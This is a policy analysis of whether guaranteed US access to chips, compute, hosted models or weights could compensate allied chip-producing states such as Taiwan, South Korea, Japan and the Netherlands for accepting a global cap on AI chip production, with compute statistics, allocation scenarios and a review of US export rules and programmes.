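# Guaranteed access to American AI as a substitute for allied sovereign AI under a chip production cap

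## What would allies give up, and what would they get in return?

A production cap on AI chips is an agreed limit on the number of chips, or their total computing power, that the world's factories may produce in a given period. No cap exists, but several groups of researchers proposed one in 2025 and 2026, hoping to slow the development of AI systems they regard as dangerous. A cap would need the consent of the places that make the chips, their memory and the machines that print the chips, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. The last three have defence treaties with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American support without one.

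A cap on chip production would leave allied governments with less hardware for their own AI. The United States could compensate them with an access guarantee, a commitment to keep supplying an ally with chips, computing power or models on stated terms. This would resemble the nuclear protection it extended to allies that did not build their own nuclear weapons.

### Chips, compute and the countries that make them

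An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers use these chips for training, which adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Both use compute, which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) define in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as the processing power needed to train or run AI models. People measure compute in chips or, for a single training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

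Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that these chips would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would take the same chips about eight years. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, therefore use thousands of chips at once, and a country's stock of chips largely determines what it can train and how many people it can serve.

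American companies design most of these chips and pay others to make them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent roughly $53 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025. Much of that money goes to Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the processors in AI accelerators, according to Scher and colleagues. It also essentially controls CoWoS, the packaging process that joins the processor to its memory. TSMC has a smaller but still dominant share of contract chipmaking overall, which includes older chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts that share at 72.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC.

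South Korean firms receive more than four-fifths of the revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that an AI chip needs beside its processor to feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent (rounding takes the total to 101). Samsung may have since overtaken SK hynix. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that puts third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix.

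One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japan's role is harder to sum up in one figure because its companies supply silicon wafers, the light-sensitive coatings called photoresists, the blanks for the masks that carry a chip's pattern, and much of the equipment that coats, cleans and tests wafers. Al Ramiah and colleagues include photoresists and mask blanks in their list of inputs that an international body should track.

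The allies that make AI hardware have little of it themselves. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. That leaves around 5 percent for all other countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

AI chips also use some parts of the supply chain much more heavily than others. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* found that the four big American designers took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. A cap would therefore affect memory and packaging most. TSMC's advanced wafer lines have many other customers, including phone makers, while HBM factories have few. Memory makers can shift some capacity to other products, though. SK hynix moved part of its capacity to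 ordinary server memory in 2026, when its newest HBM was late.

### Proposals for a production cap

The fullest legal text is MIRI's proposed agreement, by Scher and colleagues. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, and create an Executive Council to oversee these measures, with the United States and China as its first members. One paragraph of Article VI contains the cap, saying the Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The cap has the narrow purpose of preventing a country from leaving the agreement with a large surplus of chips or factories and racing to superintelligence before others had time to react. The Council would therefore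 limit production to replacing ageing chips and allowing modest expansion for approved uses.

Other clauses in the same draft matter at least as much to the producing countries. Members could sell one another finished chips with a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would require consensus in the Executive Council. Under the Council's initial membership, ASML would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to ship a lithography machine to South Korea. Article VIII also lists advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips as restricted research. This matters to Taiwan and the Netherlands because their leading companies depend on being a generation ahead.

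Al Ramiah and colleagues give the cap a larger role. They want a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop dangerous training runs, and they see limits on chip production as a way to slow the growth of compute while safety testing catches up. Producing countries or blocs (they name the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would set quotas for their manufacturers and coordinate through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". They base the system on OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles change. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its supply of lithography tools.

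Two proposals would stop production outright. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) sketch a "Chip Production Moratorium" that would pause the making of new AI compute worldwide. They favour it because it would be easier to verify. Factories for advanced chips are few, expensive and fragile, and rival states can check for themselves whether a factory is running much more easily than they can check what a data centre is computing. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an early 2026 forum post by the technologist Itay Knaan Harpaz, makes a related case for halting new chips bound for data-centre training clusters. He argues that published models trail the best private ones by months and that anyone can cheaply strip out their safety training, so only control over hardware can still hold. Existing chips would keep running. He accepts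 a cost in the trillions of dollars, and he would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements on chip fabrication. In practice, this would require the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan, but the post offers them nothing in particular in return.

Even among people who want binding limits on AI, only a minority favour capping chip production. An earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, limits the compute used to develop an AI system but not chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts eight detailed proposals by the measures each contains, to find where enforcement would fail first. Only two, by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include a production cap. The analysis is fairly encouraging about feasibility. It finds that so few companies make the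 crucial parts that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and that the main difficulty is finding chips that already exist. But it assesses only technical feasibility and expressly sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which would account for almost all of an ally's objections to a cap.

The idea has little political support for now. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI in September 2026, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing the technology conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be impossible.

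### The exchange

Allies would give up sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state controls itself. This capacity has several layers, and a country can control one without the rest. It might own a data centre full of American chips, or train a national model on machines that it rents abroad. Lawfare has observed that many governments are pursuing sovereign AI partly to hedge against the chance that the United States will change the rules, restrict access or use dependence as leverage. Some American officials think the effort is misguided. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts the view of the State Department's Jacob Helberg that countries trying to own their compute, data and models will end up with undersized copies of last year's breakthroughs.

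The bargain would begin with the United States, China and the producing states agreeing on a cap on annual chip output. The producing states would license their factories up to that amount, and companies such as TSMC and SK hynix would give up sales they would otherwise have made. Buyers would want more chips than the cap allowed, so someone would have to decide how to divide them.

The published proposals mostly don't specify what allies would give up or get in return, and their defaults do not favour allies. If the Executive Council permits little more than the replacement of old chips, current owners can keep what they have, and a world split 75, 15 and 5 stays split that way. National quotas like those Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would not change this, because they govern chip production rather than ownership. Taiwan could hold the largest quota in the alliance and still export nearly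 everything it made. An ally would lose some export income and, probably more important over time, the option of building up AI capacity later. The value of that option depends on how tight the cap is.

In return, the United States would promise access to what the ally can no longer build or buy for itself. An advanced chip factory costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build, according to Knaan Harpaz, so an ally that gave up a planned factory could not quickly reverse the decision. The United States would provide access on an ongoing basis and could stop at any time.

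The value of the promise also depends on whether limits on training accompany the cap. MIRI's draft would ban training anything larger than 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the scale of leading models in mid-2025, and its restrictions on research would hold back progress by other routes. The frontier would stay roughly where it is, and some models near it, including DeepSeek-R1, have public weights that anyone with enough hardware can run. An ally would then be short mainly of chips for inference. Barnett and colleagues treat controls on existing compute as a helpful extension to a moratorium on new chips, but one that may not be necessary. Without those controls, American companies could keep training new models on the very large stock of chips they already own. An ally would then need access to each new model as it appeared, and would fall behind whenever it didn't get one.

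### Four kinds of access, and how each could end

"Access" can mean at least four different goods, and they differ greatly in what an ally would still have if the supplier's government ordered a cutoff.

| What the ally receives | Where it sits | How Washington could withdraw it | What the ally still has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The ally's own data centres | Refuse further exports, repairs and updates | Installed chips, until they wear out or fall behind |
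| Remote compute | A US company's data centres | Order the company to close the account | Its own data and models, if it kept copies, but no machines to run them on |
| Use of a hosted model | A US company's servers | Order the company to block the user | Past outputs only |
| A copy of the weights | The ally's own servers | Withhold later versions | A working model that slowly dates, provided the ally has chips |

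Hosted models are the easiest to take away. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once the technology has spread. In June 2026, a single Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models for every customer on the same day. Partial restrictions matter too. That month, government concerns also led OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes as part of an ad-hoc licensing regime that creates uncertainty at home and abroad.

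Remote compute is nearly as exposed to a cutoff, but a government that rents machines can train or install a model of its own choosing. If it keeps copies, it can take that model elsewhere after a cutoff, though under a tight cap there might be no spare capacity elsewhere.

Chips are a firmer guarantee because allies take possession of them. Washington can refuse future shipments, and as of March 2026 the Commerce Department had drafted rules that would require American approval for virtually all AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). But Washington cannot as easily cut off chips already delivered, which keep working. Scher and colleagues put a chip's useful life at only a few years, so even a generous delivery would help an ally only temporarily.

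That picture assumes chips as they are today, but most people who want production caps also want chips with built-in controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend "offline licensing", in which each chip would be allowed a fixed number of operations and would shut down or slow severely once it had used them up, unless an outside authority renewed its licence. This works without an internet connection. The simplest version needs only a firmware update, which they think is feasible within a year, though well-resourced actors could tamper with it. Article VII of MIRI's draft allows for remote deactivation, so that the Executive Council could disable chips whose use it cannot verify. Inspectors would value such features, but they would make the most durable thing on offer to an ally about as revocable as a cloud account. Under MIRI's draft, China would also share control of remote deactivation.

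A copy of the model weights is the hardest form of access to revoke. "Model locking" would address this by encrypting the weights so that only authorised chips could run them, but Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to need special hardware and one to five years of research. Weights are also useless without chips, and an ally that received both would have something close to sovereign AI, though it could not produce the next model. Allies could trust this form of access most, but the designers of a cap would least like to grant it, because the case for a cap rests on keeping dangerous capability in few hands. Barnett and colleagues consider security for model weights and limits on open release essential to most plans for a halt.

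### How far anyone has joined the two

Scher and colleagues suggest that benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage countries to join, but they do not specify amounts, duration or a supplier. In their commentary on Articles VI and VII, they add that members may make, own and use AI chips under supervision without provoking a protective response from other states, which they call a positive incentive. This offers little to Taiwan or South Korea, which already make and use chips without asking permission. The commentary also allows for harsher treatment of outsiders, who could lose the right to rent chips in member countries or to use hosted models. Access in this scheme is largely a reward for joining, and losing it is the penalty for staying out. A coalition under American and Chinese leadership would decide both, which differs from an American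 promise to a particular ally. The draft also offers a possible seat on the Executive Council to states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to proposing compensation when they cite a precedent from farming. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the US government paid farmers to grow less, and they think a similar mix of incentives and penalties could suit chipmakers. Such payments would make up for a company's lost sales but would not help a government that wanted the chips.

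Other proposals deal with allied partnerships or access to AI, but not with a cap on chip production. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a club of close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, that would use export controls to keep chips, large clusters and frontier model weights from outsiders. Its members would accept no limit on their own production. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, advises governments to secure their supply by building modest models of their own and making a variety of deals to import the best foreign ones, again without a cap. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, may come closest to the bargain in outline. He pairs a non-proliferation treaty for AI with a US-led allied partnership and asks how governments could be given reasons to take part, but he is concerned with secret training runs rather than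 the output of chip factories.

Nobody appears to have worked out the full exchange, in which named allies accept a limit on chip production and the United States owes them a stated quantity of chips, compute or model access for a stated time. The missing terms matter because the United States could meet an unspecified promise of "access" by supplying a large number of chips or only a login, and as things stand it would decide which.

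## What would a production cap cost allies that want AI of their own?

An access guarantee has to make up for whatever the cap takes away. Allies have little AI compute today, so they would mostly lose capacity they hope to buy later.

### Who has the compute now

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its split of 75, 15 and 5 percent for the United States, China and the European Union on a May 2025 count of large AI clusters by the research group Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that this count covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but considers the split between countries broadly right. The blueprint's chart for October 2025 gives the six G7 members other than the United States a total of 79,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia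 H100), compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The ratios are more useful than the totals, which fall well short of the world's real stock.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves around 18 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI now works from customs records, which cover more chips because nearly all advanced ones pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share is rising and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so China, Europe, the Gulf states and all the Asian allies shared the other 22 percent.

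Even these figures probably overstate how much computing power the allies control, because they record where chips are, not who controls them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which counts their chips in every country. A data centre outside Amsterdam or Osaka may add to the Dutch or Japanese total even though a company based in Seattle controls it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. They found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in South Korea.

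### What it costs to catch up

Scher and colleagues give a price of about $31,000 for an H100, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost roughly $3.1 billion before buildings and power. A government could realistically aim for that size, since the EU plans at least that many chips for each of its five "gigafactories". The leading cluster in 2025 also cost about that much. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of keeping up as follows.

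| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

On this path the cost of the largest training run more than doubles each year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) similarly estimates that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. If a government matched the leaders in 2025 and then stopped buying, by 2028 its cluster would have cost about a seventh as much as the leading one.

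Frontier companies also need compute for experiments before a final training run and for serving customers after it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. European governments have spent far less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts their public AI contracts at about $3.7 billion over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, slightly more than the chips in one 100,000-chip cluster would cost. The EU has since committed over €20 billion to AI computing, which would considerably increase Europe's public spending on AI if the EU can get the chips.

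### What governments are buying

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China in its Sovereign AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 184 projects as of June 2026, of which 59 percent are for infrastructure such as data centres and chip clusters, 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it made up 80 percent of the 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). So governments that want sovereign AI mostly start by buying chips, which a cap would ration.

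The projects cover 67 countries, but the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine money already spent with budgets and announced intentions, so Japan's high rank reflects its plans more than its installed hardware. A cap would therefore hurt Japan more than its current share of compute suggests.

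Most of this sovereign AI depends on American companies. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, have an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS points out that a national data centre reduces a government's dependence on American cloud companies but leaves it dependent on American chip designers. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the index's April and August editions, though some of those projects may have unannounced partners.

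This dependence weakens the claim that a cap would take away allies' sovereignty, since few of them have much. They would still lose something by exchanging purchased chips for a service that Washington can cut off more easily. Some governments are already responding to that risk. Models trained from scratch, rather than built on a foreign model, now make up about 40 percent of the index's model projects, and CNAS attributes their growth to fear of a cutoff. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion.

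### A cap alone, or a cap with a limit on training

How much an ally would lose depends heavily on whether governments limit only new chips or also ban large training runs. Suppose an ally already owns a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically gets useful work out of about 40 percent of that capacity. The cluster then delivers

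100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

It would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and 10^24, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours.

Under a cap on new chips alone, the ally could train a 10^26 model within a month, but American developers would have far more compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at 15 million in January 2026. The United States has 72 percent of that, or almost 11 million H100-equivalents, which is more than a hundred times the size of the ally's cluster. Epoch AI also found that the top AI labs do not use most of the world's AI compute. American developers could therefore keep enlarging their training runs for some time without new chips, by taking over existing ones that now do other work. An ally has no comparable reserve, and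 the cap would stop it from buying more chips to narrow the gap as frontier models improved.

With the ban added, owning 100,000 chips would hardly help an ally train models, because it would reach the limit in an afternoon and could not legally train anything larger, even with ten times as many chips. Some existing national models also exceed the limit. One is A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom built with South Korean government support. According to CNAS, it uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a standard rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit.

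Such a ban would stop everyone from advancing but leave some ahead. The draft lets people keep using existing AI, so American companies could go on running models they had trained above the limit before it took effect. Allies without such models would need access to them or have to make do with open-weight ones. They would also need chips for inference, for which a large cluster is very useful. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, and chips producing text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the ally's cluster ran at a tenth of its peak speed, it could produce some 13 trillion tokens a day from a model of A.X K1's size. That is about 250,000 a day for each of South Korea's 52 million people, which is plenty for conversation but much less ample if companies and ministries run AI agents around the clock.

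### Who would get the chips

A cap on yearly chip output also needs a rule for dividing the chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the stock was 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, it was about 4.5 million a year earlier, and factories added roughly 10 million during 2025. The table divides a cap of 10 million a year, with amounts in millions of H100-equivalents. It measures economic size by share of world output at market exchange rates, rounded to 26 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China.

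| Rule for dividing 10 million a year | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute acquired since 2022 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Economic size | 2.6 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| American buyers first | Up to 10 | What is left | What is left |

In the last row, there might be no chips left for allies. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On that trend, the world would buy about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and American buyers, with a 78 percent share, would take nearly 20 million, twice the capped output. China would presumably keep the chips its own factories made. Allies would depend on Washington to set some chips aside for them, which would be a form of access guarantee.

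Allies would do far better if chips were divided by economic size. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together produce about 7 percent of world output, so they would share around 700,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for seven clusters like the one in the example. The EU as a whole would get about 1.8 million, compared with 500,000 if chips were divided by present compute, of which it has 5 percent.

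After a few years, the rule for dividing new chips would matter more than who owned the old ones. Once today's chips wear out, every country will have only the chips it received under the cap. The rest of the world, excluding China, starts with 2.7 million H100-equivalents, against 10.8 million in the United States. If new chips were divided by economic size, it would overtake the United States in total compute in under three years, even if no chip ever wore out. Washington seems unlikely to agree to that. A cap that allowed only replacements would preserve the American lead.

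Dividing chips by current share would also require a rule for whose share each chip counts towards. If the cap counted chips by owner, American cloud companies' data centres in allied countries would use up the American allowance and leave the host's free. If it counted them by location, those data centres would use up the host's allowance, and a company such as Microsoft could fill an ally's quota.

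### A shortage that already exists

Chip production had become the tightest limit on AI expansion by spring 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC's chief executive put demand at about three times what the company could make. Customers have booked its most advanced production, at 2 nanometres, through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. SK hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although computing power normally gets cheaper as newer chips arrive.

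This shortage suggests how a cap would work without a rule for sharing. American buyers took a larger share of new compute in the first half of 2026 than their average since 2022. That is partly because of export controls on China, but the largest American companies also have the most money and the longest contracts. CNAS notes that much capacity is unavailable at any price because other customers have already reserved it. Most allied governments do badly in such a market because they are late buyers with modest budgets.

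The same evidence suggests that a cap at current output would deprive allies of few chips at first, because factories could not make many more anyway. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, and from then on the cap would block chips that factories were able to produce. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, they would be almost sixteen times the 2025 level by 2028, though limits on money and electricity may well prevent that. A government deciding whether to accept a cap would have to weigh that possible abundance against today's scarcity. CNAS also observes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage, and a cap would prolong both the scarcity and the leverage.

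### Could allies have reached the frontier anyway?

Perhaps allies would lose nothing important, because they were never going to build frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues concede that no single middle-sized country could sustain a frontier programme without something like a wartime economy. Woodward and Rogoyski consider training at the leaders' pace out of reach for nearly all states, but not control over inference, deployment and data. Chips are only part of the difficulty. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that how quickly a data centre can get power affects its returns more than taxes or electricity prices do, and Germany, which has the longest waits, came last in their ranking. The gigawatt-scale sites that France and Australia plan will at best match what industry leaders built years earlier.

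Evidence from December 2026 makes the gap look smaller. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer argues that better algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability. He also discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish adds that some were well below that figure and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. The ally's cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster of about 32,000 chips could do it in three months, and several allied governments could afford its cost of around $1 billion.

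However, Anthropic keeps its best algorithms secret, and McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a newcomer would need more compute for the same result. The disclosure also covers most of the year's models but not all of them, and a reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. If the chips in the 100,000-chip cluster last four years, using them for 29 days consumes about $60 million of their purchase price. Anthropic spent well over a hundred times that on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, although some of it went on serving customers. An ally could probably train one respectable model, but keeping up with the next three would also require a research programme.

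If algorithms drive most AI progress, as Kaplan's figures suggest, a chip cap would slow the leading companies less than its designers hoped. McCandlish expects progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research. Allies would still go short of chips, because serving a population takes hardware no matter how efficiently the model was trained. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes restrictions on algorithm research to try to slow algorithmic progress too. A production cap alone has no such restrictions, so allies would be giving up chips for a slowdown that might not happen.

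A national model can also be useful when it is far from the frontier. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. A cap that left room for modest clusters would not affect most such uses, but it would do more damage to an ally's bargaining position. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Europe owns about 5 percent, which gives it little of that protection, and a cap that allocated chips by current shares would keep it from gaining more.

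## What does the United States offer its allies now?

Since January 2025 the United States has offered chips and models to other countries several times. These offers are the best evidence of what Washington will commit to in writing and how long it keeps those commitments, though it intended none of them as compensation for a production cap.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The earliest offer was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The regulation required an American licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted favoured buyers. It also controlled the weights of the largest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The framework sorted countries into three groups.

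| Group | AI chips | Closed weights from training runs above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen close allies | No limit for companies based there | No licence needed for companies based there |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with extra room for small orders and approved companies | Licence needed |
| China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

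The top group included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands but not Poland, Portugal, Greece or the Baltic states, although they belong to NATO. A country in the middle group could roughly double its allowance by signing a security arrangement with Washington. A cloud company from one of the eighteen countries in the top group could get a single approval to build in most of the world, but only if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI compute inside the group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it.

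The framework allowed the eighteen allies to buy chips, but it did not oblige Nvidia to sell to them or the American government to make any set quantity available. Its value to an ally lay mostly in the limits on other countries, since a ceiling on sales to India or Brazil leaves more chips for Japan when factories can't meet demand. A production cap would make this preferential treatment much more valuable because the shortage would be permanent.

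The control on weights would have aged badly, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, fall below its threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, formally removed it. The Bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, noted that the framework had "never been enforced". The eighteen allies lost their preferred status after four months, before it had any practical effect, because the US administration had changed and not because of anything they did.

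### The rules in force since November 2026

The Bureau's new rule has no list of favoured allies. Companies can generally buy AI chips without a licence unless their country is on a list of destinations that need one. The rule expanded that list to include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Singapore had signed a joint declaration with Washington on protecting AI technology only days before the rule.

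The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule took effect the day it was published, with sixty days for public comment afterwards. An ally that can buy freely today is therefore not assured of advance warning if that changes.

Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need the new licence for the five countries, provided they meet reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore install chips in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company could. Such chips create jobs in the host country and shorten delays for users, but the country's access to them is as easy to cut off as its access to any other rented machines.

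The rule also applies to chips that a buyer already has. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply a significant volume of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Operators that were already supplying these companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt. Owning chips is still the most durable access on offer, but the owner accepts continuing American regulation of who may use them, which Washington can enforce by withholding further shipments.

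### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's main replacement for the framework is a sales programme. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, or bundles that run from chips to applications (Executive Order 14320). The department requested public comments on the programme's design that October (Federal Register, 2025) and invited companies to apply the following April. It has since renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

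The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out what a package must contain. A group of companies has to cover five layers:

1. Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care or government administration.

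The group must be able to supply all five, though a customer may buy only some of them. It can apply without a particular customer in mind. Its lead company must be American, and no member, subcontractor or local partner may be from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

The rules on American content directly affect the states that produce the chips. The Commerce Department presumes that a package meets its hardware test if at least 51 percent of the value of the hardware layer comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package built around AI chips could have trouble reaching that share, since Taiwan makes the processors and South Korea makes most of the memory. But the hardware layer also includes cloud services, and Commerce can still approve a package that falls short.

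Foreign companies can join a consortium, but their roles are limited. In exceptional cases Commerce will accept a foreign firm as a "National Champion Enterprise", which may be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI models, but only in a package for its own country. Samsung, for example, could lead the hardware side of a package for South Korea but not for Japan. Closed models otherwise have to be at least 51 percent American-owned. The rule for open-weight models is looser, because an American company can satisfy it by deploying and supporting a model someone else developed, as long as the developer is not from a country of concern. A French open-weight model could therefore qualify for a package sold in Germany, with an American company running it.

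Successful packages go on a "menu" that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. Officials give each package one or more benefits when they judge this to be in the American interest. These benefits include introductions and advocacy, a place at official events, priority in export licensing, and referrals to federal agencies that provide finance. Applicants can say which kinds of support they would find most useful, such as loans, loan guarantees, or political risk insurance.

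All these benefits go to the sellers, and none is certain. Under the call for proposals, a place on the menu does not guarantee an export licence, financing, or American advocacy for the package. The call does not specify how long a consortium must keep serving a customer, what happens to the customer if the US government changes its export rules, or who gets priority when chips are scarce. A buyer would sign a contract with companies that remain subject to every American export control, including the conditions on their licences. If the government ordered them to stop serving the buyer, the programme would give the buyer no right to object.

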